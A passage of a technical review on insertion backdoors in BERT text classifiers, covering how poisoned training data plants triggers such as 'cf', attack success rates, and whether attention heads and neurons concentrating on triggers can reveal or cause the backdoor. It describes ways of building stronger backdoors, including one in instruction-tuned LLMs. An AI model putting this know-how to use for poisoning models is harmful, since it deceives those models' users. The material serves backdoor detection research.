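# Attention concentration and trigger-sensitive neurons in text classifiers with insertion backdoors

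## Backdoored text classifiers, attention heads and neurons

A text classifier is a model that assigns text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. An attacker who can influence how the model learns can plant a backdoor in it. The backdoored model labels ordinary texts about as well as any other model, but it gives a label chosen by the attacker (the target label) whenever a text contains a particular feature (the trigger). Some papers call such models "Trojaned". In the most studied case, the trigger is a word or phrase that the attacker inserts in the text. Researchers who looked inside these models found that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, put most of their weight on the inserted word, and that some internal units respond strongly to it. How useful these traces are for finding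 or removing a backdoor depends on how reliable they are and whether they cause the wrong label or merely accompany it.

### Making an insertion backdoor

The attacker copies some of the training texts, inserts the trigger in each copy, changes its label to the target label, and trains the model on the copies together with the ordinary texts. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, give an example from a sentiment classifier. A review opens with "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren" and continues in the same admiring tone, and the backdoored model labels it positive. When "Entirely" is added before "Brilliant", the model labels the review negative, although a human reader would find the praise just as strong, if not stronger.

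The model can learn both behaviours because its training data mixes ordinary and altered texts. It can reduce its training error on the ordinary texts only by using what the review says, but on the altered copies it can do so by tying one token to one label. That is much easier to learn, especially if the token occurs nowhere else. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, therefore used the rare strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts and give the attack away. "Entirely" is something of a compromise, since it looks natural but real reviewers write it too. In one of the paper's test sentences, which complains about a "lifeless movie", inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raises the model's confidence that the sentence is positive from 0.10 percent to 100 percent.

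The share of training texts altered varies a good deal between experiments. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes attacks that alter 10 percent of the training texts outside the target class, while Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, altered half of the negative reviews in a film-review dataset. Long texts may also need more copies of the trigger. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word in sentences of about 11 words and 30 in emails of about 328 words. The trigger's position seems to matter little, since they repeated the sentence experiment five times with random positions and the attack worked on every sentence each time. The attack was less effective on emails. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the user's data, the best attack that preserved ordinary performance flipped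 just under 60 percent of the spam messages, perhaps because spam contains so many other strong clues.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on clean inputs, that is, inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is a fraction:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs, originally of another class, that receive the target label) / (all triggered inputs originally of another class)

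The restriction to other classes matters because a positive review that stays positive proves nothing when "positive" is the target.

Even a model without a backdoor has a rate above zero, since every classifier makes some mistakes. Kurita and colleagues, who call the same quantity the label flip rate, measured 4.2 percent for a clean sentiment model and 100 percent for their poisoned models when the attacker knew the user's dataset. Accuracy on clean inputs was 92.9 percent for the clean model and between 91.5 and 93.1 percent for the poisoned ones, so a user who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

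### Inserted and distributed triggers

An insertion trigger is a fixed character, word, phrase or sentence that the attacker adds to the input, such as the word "cf". *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Its trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", which the attack inserted at a random place in a film review, even in the middle of another sentence.

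*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a distributed trigger, which has no single location in the text. The trigger was a syntactic pattern consisting of a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A paraphrasing program rewrote ordinary sentences into this form, changing "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The pattern accounted for 0.01 percent of the sentences in the sentiment training set. Rarity helped, as it does with trigger words, and on the validation data the rarest of six patterns had an attack success rate of 96.94 percent, compared with 88.90 percent for the most common.

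Writing style can also serve as a trigger. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrote reviews in the style of the Bible, turning a "stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord". They considered style a more abstract feature than inserted text, and added a second training objective that made the model distinguish rewritten texts from ordinary ones. Against BERT, the language model in most of these experiments, the second objective raised the attack success rate on film reviews from 92.16 to 94.70 percent, compared with 100 percent for inserted words and sentences in the same tests. A combination of word substitutions can also act as a distributed trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) still uses both the syntactic pattern and the Bible or poetry style as test cases.

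A backdoor's effect is harder to measure when the trigger is a rewrite of the text than when it is an insertion. An insertion adds a known string and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but a paraphrase may change almost every word, so a difference in the model's behaviour can come from the trigger or from the new wording. The style-attack paper also reports a separate experiment on a BERT classifier with no backdoor. Each film-review sentence was rewritten up to 50 times, and for 91.47 percent of the sentences at least one rewrite changed the label. Human judges found that only 49.5 percent of a sample of these successful rewrites kept the original sentiment. These rewrites were selected because they changed the label, so the figures do not carry over directly to the backdoor tests, but part of the measured success of a style trigger may come from the rewriting rather than the backdoor.

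### Poisoned data and poisoned models

If the attacker controls only the data, they place altered texts in a public dataset, and the victim unknowingly trains a model on them. The victim has the dataset and can search it for odd texts. If the attacker instead trains the model and publishes its weights (the numbers set during training), the victim never sees the altered texts, which makes the attack harder to defend against.

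Users often download a pre-trained model, which has learned general patterns from a large body of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled texts for their own task. Kurita and colleagues attacked this practice with a poisoned pre-trained model. Zhao and colleagues consider a defender in the same position who has only clean texts, has no trusted copy of the model, and knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, assume a somewhat better-equipped defender, who has downloaded a classifier that someone else fine-tuned and has only a few clean texts, but can get the original BERT from its official source for comparison.

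One might expect fine-tuning on clean texts to wash the backdoor out. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues tested BERT sentiment classifiers directly after poisoning and after a further round of training on clean data:

| Trigger | Attack success, no further training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, after clean fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 92.20% | – | 92.20% |
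| Rare word | 100% | 90.88% | 99.89% | 91.54% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 90.82% | 99.67% | 91.70% |
| Syntactic pattern | 98.18% | 90.93% | 91.53% | 91.60% |

The attack altered 20 percent of the training texts in the first condition and 30 percent in the second, so the comparison is not quite a before-and-after test of the same models. Still, the inserted triggers remained almost as effective.

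It is fairly clear why a backdoor triggered by a rare word survives fine-tuning on clean texts. The model represents each token in its vocabulary with a list of numbers called an embedding, and fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a token that the clean texts do not contain. Those texts also have no examples that pair a trigger such as "cf" with the correct label, so the training does not correct the association between the trigger and the attacker's label. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored sentiment classifiers on 64 clean texts, the attack success rate on one standard film-review dataset stayed at 100 percent for all seven word and sentence attacks they tried.

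Embeddings cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a trigger sentence made of common words also survives. Clean texts update the embeddings of "watched" and "movie", but they presumably don't include the full sentence with a label that contradicts the attacker's.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how the user fine-tunes the model. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the success rate of their strongest attack on sentiment classification fell from 100 to 65 percent, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.1 percent. A simpler attack, prepared on film reviews from a different dataset, succeeded only 14.5 percent of the time even at the lower learning rate. Clean fine-tuning may remove much of a carelessly made backdoor, but a user who does not know the trigger cannot directly check whether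 it has.

### Attention heads and feed-forward units in BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model that uses the words on both sides of each position and can be adapted to a new task with one added output layer. BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special [CLS] token at the front. In the base version, each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, and twelve layers then revise all the vectors in turn. For classification, the output layer receives only the final [CLS] vector (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

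Each layer has an attention stage and a feed-forward stage. The attention stage contains twelve heads, which makes 144 heads in the whole model. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. If the rows of the matrices Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the length of a key, the head's attention matrix is

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

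Each row of this matrix therefore shows how one token divides its attention among all the tokens in the text, including itself. In a text of seven tokens, if the [CLS] token attends to all of them equally, each receives a share of about 0.14. If one token's score, after the division by √d, is instead 4 points higher than the others, which are all equal, its share is e⁴/(e⁴ + 6), or about 0.90. Because the softmax is exponential, a token with a moderately higher score can receive nearly all the attention. Zhao and colleagues found this in their backdoored model, where an inserted "bb" received more than 90 percent of the [CLS] token's attention in several heads.

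The head's output for token i is the sum, over all tokens j, of the share A(i,j) times the value vector of token j. A token with a large share therefore adds very little if its value vector is close to zero, so the shares alone do not measure influence.

In the feed-forward stage, each token's vector passes separately through a small network. A first set of weights turns the vector's 768 numbers into 3,072, and a function then brings strongly negative values close to zero. A second set of weights turns the result back into 768 numbers. The 3,072 intermediate values are the activations of the layer's feed-forward units, or neurons. A unit's activation can stay near zero for almost all texts and become large for one unusual token, and the unit's outgoing weights then push that token's vector in a particular direction.

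Only attention carries information between token positions, so an insertion backdoor must use it for a trigger in the middle of a review to affect the [CLS] vector. The same is true of every ordinary word that affects the label, and a word's influence could be spread in small shares across many heads. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether attention concentrates heavily on the trigger.

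### Two claims about the traces

One claim about backdoored text classifiers is that an inserted trigger draws most of the attention weight in certain heads. Lyu and colleagues reported in 2022 that heads focused on another token in the clean input shift their focus to the trigger when it is present. Another claim, which grew out of work on image classifiers, is that certain neurons are inactive on clean inputs and become active on triggered ones.

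For each claimed trace of a backdoor, we can ask whether it is common in backdoored models, whether it is rare in clean ones, and whether it causes the wrong label. Attention heads that concentrate on one token also occur in clean models, so detecting backdoors by concentration alone would raise many false alarms.

Testing whether a head or neuron causes the backdoor behavior requires an intervention. A researcher can prune it, which means disabling it so that it passes on no information, and then measure whether attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. Even a positive result would not show where the attacker's change lies. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) describes a backdoor that alters only the embedding of the trigger word. Every head and feed-forward unit in such a model keeps the weights it had before the attack, so any unusual activity in them is a response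 to the altered embedding.

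## How much attention trigger tokens receive in backdoored models

The largest comparison of attention in clean and backdoored text classifiers is the 2022 study by Lyu and colleagues, who trained 1,375 BERT sentiment models, 686 with a backdoor and 689 without. They used four review datasets: IMDB (long film reviews, 900 models), SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews, 200), Yelp (200) and Amazon (75). The large sample matters because an attention head in any single model may favour a word for reasons unrelated to an attack.

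Lyu and colleagues drew each trigger at random from a list of 1,450 neutral words and characters, using a single character, a word, or a phrase of two or three words. They also varied the learning rate and the type of classifier on top of BERT. The attacks worked on 96.8 percent of triggered inputs on IMDB and at least 99 percent on the other datasets. On clean inputs, the backdoored models' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the clean models'. The models had twelve layers with eight attention heads each, or 96 heads in all. The researchers started from the standard base version of BERT, which ordinarily has twelve heads per layer, and do not explain the difference.

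### Focus heads and drifting heads

To decide whether a head concentrates on one token, Lyu and colleagues take each row of its attention matrix and find the token with the largest weight. A head passes the test on a text of n tokens if, for some token t,

(number of tokens that give their largest weight to t) / n > α

A head that passes on more than β texts of a fixed test set is a focus head.

The sentence "the acting is brilliant and the plot works" has ten tokens, counting the [CLS] token at the front and the separator token that BERT adds at the end. With α = 0.6, a head passes on this sentence only if at least seven of the ten tokens give their largest weight to the same token, since six would only equal the threshold. If seven do so for "brilliant", the head passes with "brilliant" as its focus. If the attacker then inserts "entirely" before "brilliant", and eight of the eleven tokens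 give their largest weight to "entirely", the share is 8/11, or 0.73, and the focus has moved to the trigger. A head in which this happens in enough sentences is called a drifting head.

The test counts the rows in which a token has the largest weight but ignores how large that weight is. In a ten-token text, a weight barely above 0.1 can be the largest in its row, so a head can pass the test while spreading its attention almost evenly. The drift rates therefore need to be read with the average weights below.

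Lyu and colleagues sorted the focus heads by the token they focus on in the clean input. A semantic head focuses on a strongly positive or negative word, such as "brilliant". A separator head focuses on a comma, a full stop or one of the special tokens BERT adds at either end. A non-semantic head focuses on anything else, such as "acting". The table shows the percentage of models with at least one drifting head of each type, with backdoored models before the slash and clean models after it.

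| Reviews | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 79 / 10 | 86 / 1 | 81 / 18 |
| SST-2 | 74 / 16 | 80 / 1 | 81 / 28 |
| Yelp | 82 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 12 |
| Amazon | 81 / 8 | 89 / 0 | 91 / 28 |

Drift is common in backdoored models on every corpus and for every type of head. In clean models, it is rare only for separator heads. On SST-2 and Amazon, 28 percent of clean models have a non-semantic head that drifts.

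Separator heads distinguish backdoored models from clean ones well partly because their threshold was stricter. Lyu and colleagues required a separator head to meet the criterion in more than 36 sentences, and other heads in more than five. If they used the same 80 sentences as in their detection experiments, a separator head had to meet it in almost half of them, while a semantic head needed only six. Accidental matches are much more likely in six sentences than in 37. Backdoored models still met the stricter requirement about as often as the looser one, so the shift in their separator heads must be very regular.

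### How many heads drift, and in which layers

A model is included in the table if even one of its 96 heads drifts, which makes false positives likely. If each head in a clean model independently had a one in a thousand chance of passing by accident, about 9 percent of clean models would have at least one such head. The number of drifting heads in a model is therefore more informative than whether it has any.

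In the average backdoored IMDB model, Lyu and colleagues found 7.0 semantic focus heads, of which 4.9 drifted, and 10.1 non-semantic heads, of which 7.0 drifted. Separator heads were more common, at 47.3, but only 13.9 drifted. If no head counts under two types, about 26 heads drifted, or more than a quarter of the model's heads. The proportions on Yelp and Amazon are similar, so an insertion backdoor in these models evidently involves more than one or two heads.

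The drifting heads are mostly in the last three of the twelve layers. This is expected for semantic and non-semantic heads, because nearly all focus heads of those types are in those layers. Separator heads occur in every layer, but only those in the final few layers drift. Lyu and colleagues infer that the late separator heads matter more for the prediction. The same pattern would also appear if training on the altered texts changed the late layers more than the early ones, and we can't determine from the counts which explanation is right.

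### The weight on the trigger

In the drifting heads of backdoored IMDB models, the trigger received an average attention weight of 0.52 in semantic heads, 0.67 in separator heads and 0.39 in non-semantic heads. Across the four corpora, the highest average was 0.76, for separator heads on Yelp, and the lowest was 0.19, for non-semantic heads on SST-2, where most of the attention went to other tokens. The trigger typically gets about half of the attention in these heads, which is a large share for one token.

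The corresponding values for clean models lie between 0.00 and 0.05, but this contrast is probably exaggerated. Lyu and colleagues cut their sentences to 16 tokens for detection, and at that length an even spread would give every token 0.06. A head whose attention has shifted to the inserted word can hardly average 0.00. The researchers averaged over all models, so a model without any drifting head presumably counted as zero.

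Dividing the attention weight by the share of models that have drifting heads gives a fairer comparison. For semantic heads on IMDB, the result is 0.02/0.10, or about 0.2, in clean models and 0.52/0.79, or about 0.66, in backdoored ones. By this estimate, the trigger gets roughly three times as much weight in a backdoored model's drifting heads as an inserted word gets in the few clean models that have them.

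Lyu and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when a token spreads its attention and low when it concentrates it. For one row of the attention matrix, with weights a₁ to aₙ, the entropy is

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + … + aₙ log aₙ)

With ten tokens and equal weights of 0.1, the entropy H is 2.30 (using natural logarithms). If one token has a weight of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, H falls to 0.50. In the drifting heads of backdoored models, average entropy fell when the trigger was present, for all four corpora and all three types of head. The researchers' method of selecting heads did not guarantee this result, because a head could move its focus from "brilliant" to "entirely" without focusing more sharply. However, the average covers only the drifting heads, so it doesn't describe the rest of the model.

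To examine separately whether the extra weight on the trigger changes the label, the researchers removed attention heads and estimated how much each attention weight contributed to the output.

### A criterion for triggered inputs only

The drift criterion requires a head to have a focus in the clean input and then lose it to the trigger. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement about clean inputs. It defines a hijacking head as one in which more than a share α of the tokens give their largest attention weight to the trigger, in more than β triggered inputs. The paper applies this criterion to BERT models and to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. Backdoored models again come before the slash and clean ones after it.

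| Data | Models with a hijacking head (%) | Hijacking heads per model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (text) | 91.87 / 7.78 | 13.22 / 0.17 |
| Yelp (text) | 92.0 / 3.0 | 16.58 / 0.05 |
| SST-2 (text) | 75 / 10 | 6.33 / 0.2 |
| MNIST (images of digits) | 96.33 / 64.33 | 21.83 / 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (images of objects) | 99.33 / 17.67 | 7.95 / 0.24 |

(The IMDB sample had 450 backdoored models. Since 413 of 450 is 91.78 percent and 414 is 92.00 percent, the printed 91.87 is probably a transposition.)

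On the text models, the simpler criterion shows a wider gap between backdoored and clean models than drift in semantic or non-semantic heads does, but a narrower gap than drift in separator heads, most clearly on SST-2. It also has the advantage of not needing a list of sentiment words. A backdoored IMDB model has 13 hijacking heads on average, while only about one clean model in thirteen has any.

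Almost two thirds of the clean MNIST image models have a hijacking head, so finding one is very weak evidence of a backdoor. The number of heads is more informative, because the clean models average two, compared with nearly 22 in the backdoored models. MNIST digits have a plain background, and a small shape stamped on it may well attract attention even in a clean model.

The two 2022 papers on text are best treated as one body of evidence. They report the same numbers of IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp models, with accuracies and attack success rates that match to two decimal places, so the researchers almost certainly measured the same models twice. The SST-2 results are not fully consistent, though. With the same α, a separator head had to pass on more than 36 sentences in the drift study, but a head had to pass on only more than five in the hijacking study. Any model that met the drift requirement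 should therefore also have a hijacking head, yet 80 percent of backdoored models had a drifting separator head and only 75 percent had a hijacking head. Different test sentences, or a looser rule for when a focus counts as having moved, could explain the gap.

As a control in the hijacking study, Lyu and colleagues also inserted a random non-trigger word into the same texts. They measured attention distance, the attention-weighted average distance between each token and the tokens it attends to. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply when the trigger was present, especially in the deeper layers, but stayed at its usual level when the inserted word was not the trigger. Clean models showed no such jump in either case. An odd word alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect. The increase is also what one would expect if tokens throughout the text attend to a single word.

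### A smaller study of IMDB models

*Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (Wang, 2024), a course report, compared 95 backdoored and 94 clean models trained on IMDB. Wang calls a head a trigger head when most tokens give their largest attention weight to the trigger and that weight is large, but gives no numerical threshold for "large".

None of the clean models had a trigger head. Wang reports that 90 of 95 backdoored models had one but gives the share as 93.68 percent, when 90 of 95 is 94.74 percent. Two tables in the same report give 93.68 percent with the matching count, 89 of 95, so a copying error seems likely. The difference is one model and does not affect the conclusion.

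The results for semantic heads are less clear-cut. Nearly all models, clean or backdoored, had heads that focused on sentiment words in clean sentences. When Wang put the trigger at the start of the sentence, 80 of 89 backdoored models had such a head that redirected its attention to the trigger, but so did 45 of 88 clean models (51 percent), compared with 10 percent of clean IMDB models in the larger study. Wang doesn't report the thresholds, so the difference is hard to explain. A word at the start of a text may also attract more attention than one in the middle.

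The two groups still differed in how often and how strongly they redirected attention. Clean models that redirected attention at all did so in 31 percent of sentences, with an average weight of 0.206 on the inserted word, compared with 91 percent and 0.693 in the backdoored models. These weights are close to the 0.2 and 0.66 estimated above from the larger study. For heads that focus on punctuation and special tokens, Wang found redirection in 89 of 95 backdoored models and two of 94 clean ones, which agrees with the larger study's results for separator heads.

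Wang's study is only partly independent because it used the same dataset, the same unusual eight-head version of BERT, attack code from the same source (the US standards institute NIST) and very similar definitions.

### All heads, and the most concentrated ones

Averages over drifting or hijacking heads cover only heads that a researcher selected for reacting to the trigger. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, measured every head in BERT sentiment models. For each token j in a text of n tokens, they computed the average weight it receives:

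(A(1,j) + A(2,j) + … + A(n,j)) / n

Each row of the matrix sums to 1, so these averages also sum to 1 over the text, and an ordinary token receives about 1/n. The values near 0.04 for ordinary tokens in the table below therefore correspond to texts of about 25 tokens.

| Token | Clean model, all heads | Backdoored model, all heads | Clean model, top 1% of heads | Backdoored model, top 1% of heads |
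|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token, clean input | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Trigger | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| Other tokens, triggered input | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Averaged over all heads, the trigger in a backdoored model receives about three times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The standard deviation, 0.172, is larger than the mean, so heads vary widely, with many giving the trigger little weight and some giving it nearly all. On clean inputs, the average is almost the same in the backdoored model (0.040) as in the clean model (0.039), so a user who only has clean texts would see nothing unusual in these averages.

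The top 1 percent of heads in the backdoored model put a weight of 0.890 on the trigger word, but part of this comes from picking the heads with the highest values, which raises the result in any model. The top 1 percent is only one or two heads in a model with 96 or 144. In the clean model, the same selection raises the weight on the trigger word from 0.042 to 0.210, so the backdoor accounts for the difference between 0.210 and 0.890. Lyu's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, reprints this table and the 2022 drift statistics with the same values, so it adds no further evidence on either.

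The concentration also depends on how the attacker trains the model. In their 2023 paper, Lyu and colleagues mainly set out to build a stronger attack. They added a term to the training objective that increases the attention weight randomly chosen heads in each layer put on the trigger. They tested it in a difficult setting, where the attacker alters 1 percent of the training texts and may insert the trigger only in texts that already have the target label. The added term raised the success rate of a rare-word attack on BERT from 21.8 to 100 percent. Measurements on models trained with such a term cannot show how much attention a trigger receives without it.

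### The word "bb" in a fine-tuned model

Zhao and colleagues, a separate group, found the same pattern in BERT. They planted a backdoor with the triggers "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn", then fine-tuned the model on clean IMDB reviews. In a short example about a bad film, "bb" received more than 90 percent of the [CLS] token's attention in five of the last layer's twelve heads (6, 8, 9, 11 and 12). Head 11 had attended mostly to "bad" in the clean version, so by Lyu and colleagues' definitions it behaved like a semantic head that drifts.

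One sentence is weak evidence, but the researchers also measured the variance of the [CLS] token's attention weights over 2,000 texts, using a maximum length of 256 tokens. The variance is zero if all tokens receive equal weight and reaches its maximum of 1/256, or about 0.0039, if one token receives all the weight. For head 6 of the last layer, the variance was below 0.0005 on clean texts and above 0.0035 on texts containing the trigger.

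These figures can be turned into weights. For n tokens, the variance is

(a₁² + … + aₙ² − 1/n) / (n − 1)

With n = 256, a variance of 0.0035 means that the squared weights sum to about 0.90. Because the weights sum to 1, the sum of their squares cannot exceed the largest weight, so the largest weight must average at least 0.90 on triggered texts. For clean texts, the variance implies that the largest weight averages at most 0.36, because its square cannot exceed the sum of the squares. The variance does not depend on which token receives the attention, but the trigger is the obvious candidate given the worked example.

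This result adds to the population studies because it concerns attention from the [CLS] token, whose vector the classifier uses, while the drift criterion counts all tokens equally. It also shows that the concentration can survive fine-tuning on clean texts. But it comes from one model with rare strings as triggers, and strong concentration is perhaps least surprising for such strings.

### Limits of the comparisons

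In all these studies, the researcher knew the trigger, inserted it and checked where the attention went. A defender cannot do this without knowing the trigger. A clean model has no trigger, so its result depends on which word the researcher inserts, and the 2022 drift study does not explain how that word was chosen. If a defender tries thousands of candidate words, a clean model has thousands of chances to show drift, so the clean rates above are likely lower than a defender would see in practice.

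The thresholds also vary. In the drift study, α was 0.5 or 0.6 on the three corpora with longer texts and 0.3 on SST-2, a lower value that Lyu and colleagues justify by the dataset's short sentences. In the hijacking study, the thresholds were 0.4 and 15 sentences on IMDB and Yelp, but 0.3 and five sentences on SST-2. In both papers, the researchers varied the thresholds and found a clear gap between backdoored and clean models over a wide range. The gap therefore seems real, though exact figures such as 79 or 10 percent depend on the settings.

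A more serious limitation is the narrow sample. Apart from those for image models, the population statistics all concern sentiment classifiers with a short neutral insertion, and nearly all come from one group. They support the claim that such a trigger usually attracts an abnormal amount of attention in a BERT sentiment model, but they are weak evidence about other cases, such as topic classifiers or models with a different architecture.

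### Newer models and other tasks

Unlike BERT, most recent language models are decoder-only, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the trigger is the eighth of ten tokens, only the last three can attend to it, so its share under the focus criterion cannot exceed 0.3. The same trigger at the start of the text could reach 1. Results for BERT and decoder-only models are therefore not directly comparable unless the researcher controls the trigger's position.

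*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers give certain heads in backdoored models highly consistent attention patterns, and that this effect recurs across several models and settings. Consistent attention is not necessarily concentrated on the trigger, however, since a head could respond to every triggered input in the same way without giving the trigger most of its weight.

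Insertion triggers also work in models that write answers instead of choosing a label. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, trained two such models, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, on 52,000 instructions and poisoned 20 percent of them so that the word "cf" made the model answer rudely. The trigger worked 83.5 percent of the time in Llama2-7B and 48.6 percent in Qwen3-8B. The backdoor is therefore present in both models, but success rates don't measure whether "cf" draws attention in them as it does in BERT.

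*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied backdoors that switch the language in which a model writes, for instance to French or German. It located the relevant heads with activation patching instead of attention weights. In activation patching, a researcher copies a component's output from one run of the model into another and observes how the result changes. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that mattered for the trigger were few and consistent, and they overlapped with those the model uses for the language itself. The model recognised the trigger before most of its layers had run, whereas the drifting heads in BERT were mostly in the last three layers. The two results need not conflict, because an early head can pick up the trigger and later heads can pass the information on, but a search confined to the late layers could miss the heads that first respond to it.

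## What happens when the affected attention heads are removed

A trigger can attract most of the attention in a head that has little influence on the label. Heavy attention to a token can also have little effect on the prediction in models without a backdoor, which led to a dispute in 2019 over whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied LSTM classifiers with one attention layer, which weights the words before the final decision. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither was consistently true. On IMDB reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37 (1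 would mean identical rankings). In one negative review, the attention highlighted the word "waste". When Jain and Wallace substituted weights that highlighted "was", the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this experiment separates the attention weights from the network that computes them. The attention layer and the rest of the model are trained together, so constructing weights by hand for one review does not show that a trained model would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can explain a prediction without being the only explanation.

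Their own tests gave mixed support to attention. When they trained the LSTM with equal weights on all words, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on IMDB fell only from 0.902 to 0.879, so learning the attention weights added little on this dataset. But the learned weights were informative. A simpler network that processes each word in isolation scored 0.905 on IMDB with the LSTM's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions.

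If Jain and Wallace are right, a weight of 0.8 on the trigger "entirely" does not show that the attacker's label depends on that weight. After a few layers of BERT, each token's vector contains information from other tokens, so the trigger could also affect the [CLS] token through a neighbouring word such as "acting". *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) cites this mixing as a reason to distrust attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument is a reason to test the heads inside the trained model. By the same argument, finding a second route from the trigger to the label would not show that the model ignores the first.

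Later work has not settled the matter. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are wrong and that one component of the attention matrix has a causal role in predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) discusses the objection that a causal explanation requires changing attention while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible in a deep network. This is a practical problem for backdoor experiments, because removing a head in layer 10 of BERT also changes the input to every head in layers 11 and 12.

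### Attention attribution

Attention attribution estimates how much each attention weight contributes to the model's output. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) introduced the method and also used it to choose which heads to prune. For a head with attention matrix A and a model output F, the attribution is

Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(sA)/∂A ds

The calculation multiplies the whole matrix by a number s that rises from 0 to 1. At each value of s, it finds the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each attention weight. It then averages the gradients and multiplies each average by the actual weight (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry).

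The gradient at the actual weights alone could mislead, because small weight changes barely affect a probability that is already close to 1. Suppose a head has a single weight w, equal to 1, and the probability of the attacker's label is 1/(1 + e^(5 − 10w)). The probability rises from 0.007 at w = 0 to 0.993 at w = 1. At w = 1 the gradient is only 0.07, but the attribution is 0.99, which is the full change in probability.

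The attributions in a head add up to the output with the head's actual attention minus the output with that attention set to zero. Each attribution is therefore one token pair's share of the effect of setting the head's attention to zero.

Lyu and colleagues calculated the attribution of attention from other tokens to the trigger in drifting heads. Values for backdoored models appear before the slash, and values for clean models appear after it.

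| Reviews | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.00 | 0.11 / 0.02 |
| SST-2 | 0.12 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Yelp | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.01 |
| Amazon | 0.27 / 0.02 | 0.22 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.02 |

These figures are averages over all models, so, like the attention weights, they need to be divided by the share of models that have drifting heads. For non-semantic heads on IMDB, this gives 0.11/0.81, or about 0.14, for backdoored models and 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, for clean ones. Rounding makes these estimates rough, and the gap is clearer in some other cases, such as semantic heads on Yelp. Still, much of the contrast in the table probably reflects how often drifting heads occur, and the inserted word may influence the output of a clean model with a drifting head nearly as much as that of a backdoored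 one.

The attributions suggest that attention on the trigger influences the prediction. They do not support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that drifting attention is the most effective way to change a model's output, because they measure the influence of the attention the model uses and do not compare it with alternatives.

### Removing the drifting heads

Lyu and colleagues used the known trigger to identify the drifting heads in each of their backdoored models. They then removed those heads by setting their attention weights to zero and blocking each head's skip connection, which normally carries a token's existing vector past the attention stage. If the heads cause the misclassification, removing them should restore the correct label, so the researchers compared each model's accuracy on triggered inputs before and after the removal.

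Removing a head and also blocking the skip connection is more drastic than ordinary pruning. With eight heads and vectors of 768 numbers, each head corresponds to 96 numbers. If the researchers blocked the matching 96 numbers in the skip connection, they also removed information that earlier layers had put there.

The table shows the gain in accuracy on triggered inputs, in percentage points. The last column is the original attack success rate minus the gain from removing all drifting heads. This works as long as the researchers measured both figures on similar texts, because the task has only two labels and so the attack fails on every triggered input that the model gets right.

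| Reviews | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads | All drifting heads | Attack success before | Estimated attack success after |
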